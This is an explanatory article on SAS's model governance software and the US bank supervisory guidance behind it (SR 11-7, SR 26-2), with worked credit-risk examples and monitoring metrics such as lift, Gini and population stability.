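# SAS Model Manager and SAS Model Risk Management: from bank model rules to AI governance software

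## Bank rules on models and the SAS products built for them

SAS Institute, an American analytics software company founded in 1976, sells two programs for managing statistical models, SAS Model Manager and SAS Model Risk Management. People who build and run models use Model Manager to store, test and deploy them, and to monitor how well they predict. They work at banks and at other organizations that score customers or make forecasts. Model Risk Management is for people who check models, mainly risk staff at banks, who use it to keep a record of every model, its reviews and its known weaknesses.

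A model, in this setting, is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates by applying statistical, economic or financial theory. A credit score is a familiar example, and it can go wrong in an expensive way. Suppose that a bank builds a score from the records of past borrowers, and that for one group of applicants the score gives a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank lends this group $100 million and expects to lose 60% of any amount that defaults. Its expected loss is the product of the three numbers:

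0.02 × 0.60 × $100 million = $1.2 million

The bank sets its interest rate to cover that sum. It then stops asking applicants for proof of income without refitting the score. Weaker borrowers get through, 4% of them default, and the loss comes to $2.4 million. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank may keep lending at the wrong rate for most of a year before anyone notices.

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned of this kind of case in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance is better known as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The bank above unintentionally misused a sound score by keeping it after its borrowers had changed. If a programming error had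 dropped missed payments from the data, the score itself would have been wrong.

### Bank rules before 2011 and the launch of SAS Model Manager

The OCC was already using the term "model risk" in 2000. That May, it sent *Risk Modeling* (2000), a nine-page bulletin numbered 2000-16, to the chief executives of all national banks. The OCC had seen several cases in which decision makers relied on wrong estimates, or read too much into model results, and seriously harmed their banks' reputation and profits. In many more cases, only luck had prevented large losses.

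The OCC had already set out much of the later guidance. It described three ways to validate a model: independent review of its logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with what later happened. Banks were to apply these, as circumstances required, to the model's inputs, calculations and reports. The OCC also wanted banks to keep a catalogue of models, use reviewers as independent as possible from the builders, and control changes to the code. It wanted control over code changes partly because a modest change in an assumption about future interest-rate volatility could hide a trading loss from senior management.

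Models gained a second use under Basel II, an international standard for bank capital that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision released in June 2004. Banks could use their own estimates to calculate how much capital to hold against loans. The inputs are the three numbers in the example: the probability of default, the share lost on default and the amount exposed. A bank whose score put the probability of default at 2% when it was really 4% would now hold too little capital as well as charge too little interest.

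Basel II required validation but did not define it, so a group of supervisors agreed on a definition, which the Basel Committee (2005) published with six principles. Validation had to establish whether ratings separate riskier borrowers from safer ones and whether the estimates are the right size. The score in the example might pass the first test and fail the second, ranking applicants correctly while estimating every default rate at half its true value. The committee gave banks, rather than supervisors, primary responsibility for validation. It prescribed no single method, since comparing forecasts with outcomes is difficult in portfolios with very few defaults. At a workshop on credit scoring models in February 2006, the OCC argued that using such models to set capital raises their model risk, and that banks should put correspondingly more weight on validating them.

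SAS announced Model Manager eight months later, on 23 October 2006, and planned to ship it that November. The launch release, SAS (2006), focuses on two commercial problems. One is model decay, the loss of predictive performance over time. SAS wrote that keeping a poor model in service is "bad for business". The other is the delay in getting models from the analysts who build them to the people who make decisions. The software tracked a model from development through testing and benchmarking to retirement, and worked with SAS Enterprise Miner, the company's data-mining tool.

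The opening paragraph of SAS's release closely resembles the OCC's bulletin, though the release mentioned no regulator. The OCC had written that banks use models to estimate risk exposure and analyze business strategies, and that trouble comes from erroneous estimates or overly broad readings of results. SAS listed "estimating risk exposure, analyzing business strategies" among the uses of models and urged managers to reduce "erroneous model output or incorrect interpretation of model results". Whoever drafted the release had probably read the bulletin. A 2007 paper by the product's makers cited both the OCC and the Basel texts.

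SR 11-7 appeared four and a half years after Model Manager, so it did not prompt the product. Bank supervisory texts from 2000 to 2005 had some influence on the design, but SAS marketed Model Manager to any organization that used models daily.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the new guidance on 4 April 2011. The OCC announced its version as Bulletin 2011-12 (OCC, 2011), which replaced the bulletin of 2000. The older bulletin had concentrated on validation, while the new guidance covered the whole life of a model, including its development, its use and the duties of the board.

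They defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that used theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into numerical estimates. A method based on expert judgment also counted if its output was quantitative.

Validation, a critical check of whether a model is sound and performs as intended, had three elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions. For the credit score, they would ask whether past borrowers resemble the people now applying. They also change the inputs slightly and watch the output, since a large jump after a small change can mean that the model is unstable.
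- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, staff check that its data and code still work as designed, and compare its results with benchmarks such as credit bureau data. They also study overrides, cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve on the model, the model often needs rebuilding.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Staff compare predictions with events. In back-testing, the main form, they use a period that played no part in building the model and an interval that matches its forecast horizon.

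Back-testing would have exposed the faulty score, but late, because a one-year forecast takes a year to test. If the $100 million consists of 10,000 equal loans that default independently, and the true default rate is 2%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 0.14 percentage points. An observed 4% is far outside that range. But loans do not default independently in a recession, so reviewers would still have to find out whether the score or the economy caused the extra defaults. For models with long horizons, the agencies also wanted "early warning" measures before the outcomes were known (missed first payments would be one for a credit score), but not as a substitute for back-testing.

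The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to prohibit the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed.

These controls depend on strong reviewers, and the agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. A validator lacks independence if their bonus depends on loan growth, and lacks standing if they can write a damning report but cannot stop the model from being used. The agencies did not rely on a model's users alone for this review, because users seldom dispute a result that favors them. Sales managers at the bank in the example would have had little reason to complain about a score that let more customers qualify.

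The agencies also expected banks to keep a central model inventory covering models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry was to list the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs (which may include other models), the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. A firm-wide inventory lets a bank see risks that a review of one model would miss, such as a dozen models that share the same house-price assumption.

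### Stress tests, IFRS 9 and the launch of SAS Model Risk Management

After the 2008 financial crisis, banks had many more models to put on that list. Supervisors in the United States and the European Union began regular stress tests, in which a bank projects its losses, income and capital through a hypothetical recession. Each kind of loan and each line of business needs its own projections, and so one or more models. The tests also added paperwork, and according to Sridhar Sourirajan's *Model risk management*, banks must submit evidence that they follow their model policies, management's approval of the models, and a record of each effective challenge and how the bank resolved it. Sourirajan led the development of SAS Model Risk Management, so he is describing demand for his own product.

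IFRS 9, an international accounting standard published in 2014 and in force since 2018, had a similar effect on banks' accounts. It requires a bank to record expected losses on a loan from the start, whereas the older standard had it wait for evidence of trouble. The bank estimates these losses over the next twelve months for healthy loans and over the remaining life of loans whose risk has risen significantly. A single mortgage portfolio may so need estimates of default, loss and exposure over two horizons and under several economic scenarios.

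SAS launched Model Risk Management in April 2015 at SAS Global Forum, its user conference. SAS opened the release with stress tests and capital, warning that banks that fail to manage their models may face higher capital requirements. The product offered a central inventory, a complete validation process, and tools for recording a model's weaknesses and plans to correct them. SAS did not name SR 11-7, but it listed "effective challenge" among the features. According to the release, the analyst firm Chartis had already ranked SAS a leader in model risk management software in 2014.

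SAS presented the product as a replacement for scattered, improvised tools. According to Sourirajan, a survey by SAS and GARP, an association of risk professionals, found that many firms still relied on general software such as Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing program. He gives no figures, and SAS stood to benefit from the finding.

Sourirajan traces the rise of model risk management to the financial crisis and to SR 11-7. That history is convincing for SAS Model Risk Management, since its features follow the 2011 guidance closely and SAS sold the product as a way to satisfy supervisors. But he overstates the legal force of SR 11-7 when he calls it a regulation that "mandates" controls, because it was formally nonbinding guidance.

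### SR 26-2

The difference between guidance and a rule was not always clear to banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the 2011 text tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations" without stating that they were unenforceable. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked the White House science office for changes. It called the guidance still an effective foundation but argued that clarifying it would remove barriers to using AI (CBA, 2025).

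On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the 2011 text in 2017, replaced it. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), carries the number SR 26-2 and gives the reasons as fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modeling. The guidance attached to it, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter than its predecessor. The main differences are these:

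| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in total assets; may also matter to smaller banks with significant model risk |
| Force | Nonbinding, but worded as expectations | No enforceable standards; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that yields estimates from theory, techniques and assumptions | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without underlying theory fall outside |
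| Level of effort | Materiality matters, with no method for judging it | Materiality follows from a model's exposure and purpose |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Quality of validation | Generally the work of people with no stake in the result | Depends on the rigor of the review, not on organizational structure |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |

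The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet calculations, although in 2011 the agencies singled out users' own spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. Banks that listed such calculations in their inventories may now remove them.

The most useful addition is the passage on materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output has in the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's use is, and models that serve regulatory requirements generally rank as riskier. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Most banks would fully review a score that governs $100 million of lending. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it, monitor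 it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

On other points, the 2026 guidance differs less from the 2011 guidance than the table suggests. The agencies had already written in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and that separate reporting lines merely support it. The 2026 guidance keeps effective challenge and all three elements of validation. The promise of no criticism is also limited. In a footnote, the agencies reserve the right to take supervisory action over violations of law, and over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that lost heavily because it neglected a credit score could therefore still face such action. The 2026 guidance is looser on timing. In 2011 a bank could use a model before validating it if, for instance, it lacked the data for the tests. In 2026 the agencies accept "an urgent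 business need" as a reason, provided that the bank takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which acts toward a goal with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other AI models alongside traditional statistical ones, so it applies to a credit score built with machine learning but not to a chatbot that drafts loan memos. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that a bank's general risk management still applies to the excluded systems. But according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must now sort out many of the problems of AI, especially agents, for themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

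The OCC took a partial step on its own on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and it covers quite ordinary systems. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Examiners may rank a system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, although such rule-based software would usually not count as a model under SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises banks that the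 framework creates no new obligations but indicates what examiners may look at.

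## SAS Model Manager: registering, testing and monitoring models

Under both the old and the new US guidance, banks test a model before they use it and keep testing it afterwards. SAS Model Manager is for the people who do this work day to day. In the current tutorial, SAS (2026) takes one credit model through the whole process. The model estimates the chance that a customer will default on a home-equity loan, which is secured on the part of a house that its owner has paid off.

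### From registration to release

The user starts with a project, which holds all the candidate models for one business problem. The project's settings identify the training data, the outcome to predict, the inputs (such as years in the current job) and the output, a probability of default. The user then imports five candidates: a regression and a decision tree built with SAS tools, a regression in Python, a decision tree in R, and a regression in PMML, a standard format for exchanging models between programs. Each comes with score code, the program that turns an applicant's data into a prediction. The user also records the model's purpose, its limitations and the person responsible for it. A History tab then lists the main actions on the project, with dates and names, according to the SAS user's guide (2022).

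The software can show two candidates side by side, with their inputs, accuracy statistics and charts. It reads the statistics from files supplied with each model, so a reviewer may be looking at the modelers' own figures. A fair comparison needs data that was not used to train any of the candidates. In *The Aftermath What Happens After You Deploy Your Models and Decisions*, Duling (2019) describes a project at SAS, where he worked, to predict which trucks in 12 fleets would need unscheduled maintenance. He rejected a neural network that did very well on its training data because it did much worse on new data.

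Before release, the user runs a scoring test, which applies the score code to a separate table. The software saves the output, the code it ran and the log. By default, only the person who created a test can see it, so a bank has to change the permissions before independent validators can check the results. Duling also used this step to choose between his two remaining models. He ran both on 20 rows of data, which was enough to show that one failed to flag the trucks that needed maintenance, but would be too few to rank two models that both worked.

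The user then names one model the champion, the one for actual use, and may keep others as challengers. Naming a champion locks its current version, and later changes go into a new one. In *Computer-implemented systems and methods for updating predictive models*, a SAS patent, Chu (2012) wanted the log to show who selected the champion, when and why. The History tab shows who selected it and when. A bank that also wants the reason can ask for it in an approval task, which the approver must complete before the process continues.

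Publishing sends the score code to the system that makes decisions. According to Chu, IT departments used to rewrite this code in another language, often more than a thousand lines of it, and a single error could cost a company millions of dollars. Model Manager avoids much of this rewriting. It also creates a validation test that runs the published model in its new location. Duling advises running this test on the same data as the earlier one, so that any difference in the scores suggests a problem in the deployment.

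### Lift decay and alerts

Once the model is in use, the user adds new data to the project. The tutorial uses one table for each quarter. The champion and its challengers can score the same tables, and the software can repeat the job on a schedule. It stores the results for each period so users can see a trend.

One of the main measures is lift, which shows how well a model concentrates the cases of interest at the top of its ranking. Chu's example is a mailing in which 140 of 2,000 test customers responded. The customers are ranked by a model's scores and divided into 20 groups of 100. A random group would contain 7 responders on average. The model's top group contains 36, so its lift for the top 5% is 36/7, or 5.14. A competing model's top group contains 32, for a lift of 4.57. For a credit score, the bank would count defaulters instead of responders.

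Lift decay compares lift now with lift at development. In an example that the product's makers used in their 2007 paper and that Chu repeats, top-5% lift falls from 5.0 to 4.5:

(5.0 − 4.5) / 5.0 = 0.10

The model has lost a tenth of its lift. The fall is measured relative to the old value because lift depends on how common the event is. If half of all customers respond, no model can have a lift above 2, and a drop of 0.5 from there would be a 25% loss. With a relative measure, a bank that runs hundreds of models can set one threshold for all of them. The bank needs to check the sign, because the patent's formal claims subtract the old value from the new one, so the same decay becomes −0.10.

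Chu provides for a warning when decay is mild and an alert when it is more serious, so a bank might set them at 10% and 20%. Staff who react to the warning may have a new model ready before the alert. But small samples can set off false alarms. In the mailing example, the top group has 36 responders, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 5, or 13%, which is above the 10% warning level.

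In the current version, users give each alert rule a priority and choose how many times a breach must occur before it counts. The tutorial's rules cover accuracy, fairness between job groups and drift in an input. Its accuracy rule uses a fixed threshold, raising an alert when the model misclassifies more than 30% of cases. That rule would be useless for a portfolio in which 2% of borrowers default, because a model that predicted no defaults would be wrong only 2% of the time.

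### Gini, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and calibration

Lift for the top 5% ignores the order of everyone else. Two other measures use the whole ranking, and a small invented portfolio shows how they work:

| Risk band | Share of borrowers at development | Default rate | Share of borrowers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1% | 40% |
| Middle | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 5% | 30% |

The Gini coefficient, which bankers also call the accuracy ratio, is calculated from the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. SAS defines Gini as 2 × AUC − 1, so 0 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. At development, the AUC for this portfolio is 0.678 and the Gini is 0.355.

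The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of defaulters and of other borrowers. In the example, the high band holds 47.6% of the defaulters and 19.4% of the others. That gap of 28.2 percentage points is the largest at any cut-off, so the KS is 0.28.

Both measures can decay in the same way as lift, but the size of the decay depends on the definition used. Chu's patent uses the name "Gini index" for the AUC. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75, it decays by 6%, while the Gini as SAS now defines it falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a decay of 17%. Only the Gini's decay would exceed a 10% threshold, although the model and the data are the same.

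Lift, Gini and KS measure how well a model ranks borrowers, so they don't detect a model that ranks them well but underestimates every default rate. That requires a calibration test, which compares predicted with actual default rates. SAS added validation reports for Basel II models in October 2012, and its documentation of measures for default models includes several calibration tests. One of them, a modified binomial test, accounts for borrowers' tendency to default together and assumes a correlation of 0.04 unless another value is set.

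Allowing for correlation makes a large difference to the earlier example, in which chance could not explain the faulty score's 4% default rate if loans were independent. In the standard model, where one shared economic shock affects all borrowers, a correlation of 0.04 means that a true default rate of 2% would produce more than 3.9% defaults in one year out of 20, and more than 5.2% in one year out of 100. SAS's test has limits at the 95% and 99% levels, so an observed 4% would be just above the 95% limit and well below the 99% limit.

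### Shifts in the data

All these accuracy measures need known outcomes. Duling's trucks supplied theirs after a month, but loans take much longer. In the meantime, the bank can watch whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The stability index does this by dividing a variable into bins and adding up, over all bins:

(current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

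In the portfolio above, the shares move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%. The low band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041. The total is about 0.063.

Chu reports a rule of thumb under which an index below 0.1 is insignificant, 0.1 to 0.25 is mild and anything higher is significant. The tutorial instead sets an alert at 0.2, and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from Minitab, another maker of statistical software, treats 0.2 as severe. Minitab suggests adjusting the thresholds according to how well they track the model's performance. Sample size also matters, because with ten bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.09 on average.

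The software applies the formula to inputs and outputs separately. According to SAS's *Types of Performance Monitoring*, the report on inputs can be produced without running the model, and the report on outputs shows how much a shift in the inputs has affected the predictions. If incomes have shifted but the scores have not, the model may not be very sensitive to income.

A model can stay accurate even when its inputs shift. In the example, the bank now has more high-risk borrowers, and its overall default rate rises from 2.1% to 2.5%. But borrowers in each band still default at the predicted rate, and the Gini barely changes, from 0.355 to 0.357. The bank may want to lend less or charge more, but it has no reason to replace the score.

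Accuracy can also collapse while the inputs look the same. Suppose the bank stops checking incomes and applicants overstate theirs just enough to resemble earlier borrowers. The shares stay at 50/30/20%, so the index is zero. If every band now defaults at 4%, the Gini falls to zero, but the bank finds out only when the loans default.

The stability index also can't detect changes in how variables relate to each other, because it is calculated for one variable at a time. Incomes and debts might each keep their old distribution while large debts become more common among people with low incomes. In a collection of papers from SAS (2020), Ming-Long Lam proposed a feature contribution index to detect such changes. This index, which Model Manager now includes, measures how strongly each input relates to the model's predictions, so the bank can calculate it as soon as it has the scores. It still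 would not detect the unverified incomes, since neither the inputs nor the predictions would change.

### From an alert to a new champion

A breached threshold does not explain why a model got worse. To find the reason, Duling used a separate SAS program to build a decision tree that predicted the model's errors. Air flow, oil temperature and engine load contributed most to the tree's predictions. He suggested that engineers examine what affects these variables, which was sensible because the tree shows where the errors occur but not what causes them.

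A breach also does not prove that the model has stopped being useful. In Duling's example, accuracy fell from the first month to the third, but the company's losses from truck maintenance also fell and rose only in the fourth month. A four-month demonstration cannot establish a general pattern, but it is a good reason to check financial results as well as statistics before replacing a model.

Chu's patent, US 8,214,308, describes how a system can respond when a model's performance decays. SAS applied for it in 2008 and received it in July 2012. Under its main claim, a computer measures a model's performance on one period's data and again on later data, then takes a "corrective action" when the decay reaches a threshold. The action can be a warning on a screen, a message to the model's builders, or a replacement model that the system builds and refits to new data, with or without human involvement.

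Chu also describes how a challenger can replace the champion if it performs better when both score the same recent data. In one version, the system compares decay as well as current performance. Decay alone would be misleading, because a challenger whose lift falls from 4.0 to 3.9 has decayed less than a champion whose lift falls from 5.0 to 4.5, but is still the weaker model.

Model Manager is less automatic than the patent allows. As of 2022, users could retrain a model from within Model Manager only if they had built it in Model Studio, SAS's own modeling tool. A data scientist refits any other model elsewhere and registers the result as a new version, which then goes through testing and approval again. This is probably an advantage for a bank, because a new version deployed automatically would not undergo effective challenge.

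Duling argues that frequent retraining should keep losses low if enough new data has come in. His chart of the benefit shows an ideal case rather than a measured result. Monthly retraining would help a one-year credit score less than a truck model, because the newest borrowers have not yet had time to default. Chu recommends that banks archive the models they retire.

### Models built outside SAS

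When it launched in 2006, Model Manager could do none of this for models built with other companies' tools. In Computerwoche's *SAS launches model manager product*, the analyst James Kobielus objected that most organizations use several data mining tools, and he argued for one system to govern them all. Two rivals, SPSS and Teradata, could already import outside models through PMML. IT World Canada's *Product Hits* (2007) described SAS as "playing catch-up". A SAS representative agreed with Kobielus and promised PMML support for the summer of 2007.

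By October 2012, SAS was advertising Model Manager's support for both PMML and R (KDnuggets, *SAS Model Manager supports SAS, PMML, R models*, 2012). A PMML file only describes a model and cannot run by itself, but version 12.1, released that year, could convert PMML into SAS code, according to SAS's list of new features. In October 2019, SAS announced Open Model Manager, a separate product for Python and R models that needed no other SAS technology.

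Kobielus's objection no longer holds for the most common tools, but SAS's own models still get the fullest support. The 2022 user's guide gives this picture:

| Type of model | Store and compare | Run and publish | Monitor | Retrain in Model Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning models from SAS Model Studio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Python and R | Yes | Yes, if the code follows SAS's format | Yes | No |
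| PMML converted to SAS code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, Java, Lua and MATLAB | Yes | No | Only with scores calculated elsewhere | No |

SAS (2025) says it extended PMML conversion in June 2025 to more model types and to versions 4.1 through 4.4 of the format. Until July 2026, SAS offered model cards, which summarize a model's purpose, data and performance, only for classification and prediction models with a full set of accuracy statistics. It now offers a lighter version for every model in the repository.

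## SAS Model Risk Management: inventory, validation and risk scoring

Model Manager can run and publish a model only if its code is in a supported format. SAS Model Risk Management does not need to run the model, so it has no such limit. It keeps a record of the model, the people responsible for it and their decisions, and it sends each person their next task. SAS advertises it for any type of model built with any technology. A bank can therefore use it for a model whose vendor keeps the code secret.

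The software divides the work among three "lines of defense", a common scheme in risk management. The people who build, own and use a model are the first line, because they take the risk. A model risk management group, the second line, oversees them, and internal audit, the third, independently checks that both are doing their jobs. *Best Practices for Effective Model Risk Management*, by two SAS employees (Garla and Dhillon, 2016), adds a "zeroth" line for the board, senior managers and the risk committee.

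*Model Risk Management with SAS*, the version 7.4 manual for customers' project teams (SAS, 2020), shows how this works at an invented bank called Sunshine Financial. The main example is a retail credit scorecard.

### Deciding what counts as a model

Before a bank adds a candidate to its model inventory, someone has to decide whether it counts as a model. The manual demonstrates this step with a different candidate, which monitors reserves for credit losses. Carrie Hunter, who also builds the scorecard, answers yes to five questions and gives a reason for each, such as "It has a financial impact" and "uses Bank data in the calculations". Kirsten Feldman of the risk group then approves the assessment. According to SAS, the risk group typically answers the questions itself, using information from the model's owner.

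The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, gives a single definition of a model. SAS writes that SR 11-7 "offers a set of five tests that candidates must pass", as Garla and Dhillon had claimed four years earlier, but the guidance contains no such list. A reader could split its definition into five parts, but none would be financial impact.

SAS says a candidate must generally pass every test, so if one test is financial impact, as Carrie's answer suggests, a bank might leave out a model that meets the official definition. The agencies dealt with impact separately, through materiality. SR 26-2 has since narrowed the definition, so banks that still use questions based on the old one should revise them. Customers can change the assessment forms in the current version, according to SAS (2024).

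In another example, Carrie enters an inflation valuation spreadsheet as a model. Kirsten overrules her because the spreadsheet contains no assumptions and uses no statistical methods. It goes on a separate list of "non-models", and the bank can link each one to any models that depend on it. These links are useful because an error in even a simple spreadsheet can spoil the results of a model that uses its output.

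### The scorecard from entry to use

The scorecard estimates exposure at default, the amount a borrower will owe if they default. Carrie is its developer and owner. In the inventory, she rates its materiality as moderate and its criticality as high, names a user and a contact in the risk group, and states that the bank will not use the model before validation. Kirsten approves its development.

Carrie then builds the scorecard and marks as complete three peer reviews, which cover the design, the finished model and the documentation. For the review of the finished model, she writes that she has reviewed the final source code and that testing has verified the results.

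Next, Kirsten opens a full validation, planned for 15 March to 15 April 2019, and her colleague Jeff Estroff assigns it to a validator, Greg Telfer. Greg rates the scorecard's materiality as high, whereas Carrie had rated it moderate. He records the outcome as "fit for intended use with conditions" and sets the next validation for September.

Jeff then records a finding (a weakness with an owner and a due date) that nobody has identified or assessed the scorecard's risks. He rates it high severity, sets a due date of 1 April, and makes Carrie both its owner and the person leading the repair. She accepts it and writes an action plan to review the scorecard and carry out a risk assessment by 30 April, 29 days after the finding is due.

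Carrie enters a closing date for the plan and sends the plan to Kirsten, who approves it and then approves the finding. Kirsten marks the validation cycle complete, and Carrie records that the scorecard is in use.

Findings and action plans have separate workflows, so one plan can address several findings. For example, if ten models each have a finding about the same faulty data source, the bank can fix the source under one plan and close all ten findings.

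### From risk tier to residual risk

In the manual's next chapter, Kirsten carries out the risk assessment. She first answers questions about the model's use, criticality and materiality. A flow chart turns the answers into a risk tier, from Tier 1 for the most material and critical models to Tier 4 for models that are not material. Kirsten decides that the scorecard estimates a risk, is highly material and does not serve a critical process such as regulatory reporting. These answers put it in Tier 1. Carrie's inventory entry had instead rated the model's materiality as moderate and its criticality as high.

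The software combines the tier with the latest validation rating to get the inherent risk, which SAS defines as the risk that would exist without any controls. Kirsten enters the rating as "fit for intended use" and leaves out Greg's "with conditions", perhaps because she has already closed the finding.

She then completes a control assessment of 47 questions in 16 groups, including these:

| Question | Kirsten's answer |
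|---|---|
| "Is the model methodology in line with the industry standard?" | Yes |
| "How complex is the model?" | Moderately complex |
| "Is the model implementation reviewed by any independent group?" | Yes |
| "Is the model owner team also the model developers / purchasers?" | Yes |
| "Could the model issues lead to a direct and material financial loss?" | No |

The answers produce a control score of low, medium or high. A grid combines this score with the inherent risk to give the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. Users can override the scores, though Kirsten does not.

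The method makes it easy to trace a rating back to its causes, but it does not cleanly separate risks, such as complexity and possible losses, from controls. It may also count possible losses twice, since they help determine a model's materiality. Kirsten's last answer in the table is hard to reconcile with her view that the scorecard is highly material, so two assessors could easily rate the same model differently.

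Validation is a control, but the manual's method uses its result in scoring inherent risk, so a better validation rating could lower inherent risk too. Garla and Dhillon had used validation for residual risk, and argued that owners can reduce only residual risk, by improving controls and fixing weaknesses.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies use "inherent risk" in yet another sense that excludes materiality. A bank that shows SAS's ratings to a supervisor should therefore explain which definition it is using.

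The ratings are most useful for deciding which models to examine first. In the manual's sample data, a dashboard shows 39 models with the highest scores for both materiality and criticality. Another screen shows a model marked as low risk although it has 20 linked sub-models. The software can display these links, but a person has to judge whether they matter, and in the manual's example a manager raises the model's criticality to moderate.

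### Monitoring, attestation and exceptions

An add-on to version 7.4 could run models and calculate measures such as Gini, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the stability index. Administrators set a lower and an upper threshold for each measure, and any value outside that range created a finding, which its owner had to accept and resolve. For example, if a credit score had a Gini of 0.355 at development and the bank set the lower threshold at 0.30, a fall to 0.25 would create a finding. The upper threshold was useful because a sudden jump to 0.90 could mean that information about defaults had leaked into the inputs.

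The current version of the software compares values calculated elsewhere with thresholds. SAS's *The 2026 Mandate* (2026) says a breach can create a finding "depending on configuration", so a bank that relies on automatic findings should check that it has switched them on.

Owners and the risk group also periodically attest, or formally sign off, that the inventory is accurate. In the current version, sign-offs on individual models feed into one for the whole inventory. This is a good way to catch outdated entries, such as an owner who has left the bank, but it is less likely to catch missing models, because nobody has to sign for an unlisted model. In 2011, the agencies wanted internal audit to check the inventory's completeness as well as its accuracy.

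Other forms cover the use of a model and changes to it. Someone who wants to use an existing model can submit a request describing the purpose, which the owner and the risk group review. A change to a model goes through a separate request, with more documentation and review if the change is material. These forms might not have helped the bank that stopped asking applicants for proof of income. It changed its lending rules but did not change the score, so its staff may have seen no reason to file either form.

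The bank can also record exceptions to its policies. In SAS's example, a backlog delays the review of a critical model, so the bank allows its temporary use before full review. The 2011 guidance accepted temporary exceptions if the bank had other safeguards, such as a validation deadline and limits on use. Garla and Dhillon show a dashboard with the percentage of models in use before validation, which would help managers notice if exceptions were becoming routine.

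### What the record proves about effective challenge

In the scorecard case, Carrie is the developer, the model owner, the finding owner and the person leading the repair. Some of this overlap is normal, since the agencies made owners responsible for proper development and the owner of a faulty model is usually the right person to get it fixed. But a developer can't peer-review her own code, and Carrie marked all three peer reviews complete herself. The manual names no other reviewer.

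The risk group's work is better evidence of effective challenge. Greg disagreed with Carrie about materiality, and Kirsten overruled her about the spreadsheet. However, the manual does not mention any tests that Greg ran. Kirsten also confirms that the risk assessment is complete before the manual shows her doing it, although this may only reflect the order of the lessons.

In its version of the 2011 guidance, the FDIC suggested looking for a pattern of validations leading to changes in models or their use. In the manual, nobody changes the scorecard after its validation, and the finding leads only to more paperwork. Kirsten's approvals show that she accepted the documents on a certain date, but not that she read them, and the attached documents are just placeholders.

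SAS could fairly reply that the manual is a tutorial for new users with few example users, and that a real bank would assign the roles differently. Customers can change the roles and workflows without programming. In an article on access control, SAS (2024) assigns validation to the risk group and explains how a bank can limit what each role may see and edit. The software also logs changes, and users enter a reason at many steps. An auditor could use this log to look for developers who had approved their own peer reviews. The control assessment would also show part of the overlap, since Kirsten answered that the owners were also the developers.

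These features make a weak process easier to find, but they do not prevent one. The software lets one person hold several positions, and a bank can configure a lax workflow as easily as a strict one. Even if a different person holds each position, reviewers can still approve everything they receive. An auditor would learn more from how often reviewers reject models, limit their use or send them back for changes.

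### The link with Model Manager

In the scorecard case, the bank's only evidence that the model is in use is a date and a "Yes" that Carrie entered. If a different version were installed later, the inventory would be wrong until someone corrected it. The current versions of both products run on SAS Viya and can share this information. In *A Unified Approach to Model Governance*, SAS (2025) explains that once a user links a model's two records, the software keeps the model's type, owner, version and validation status the same in both.

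A "Model Risk Card" then appears in Model Manager. It shows the model's risk assessments and findings, and the models that supply its inputs or use its results. For example, a data scientist about to change a house-price model could see that three loss models depend on it.

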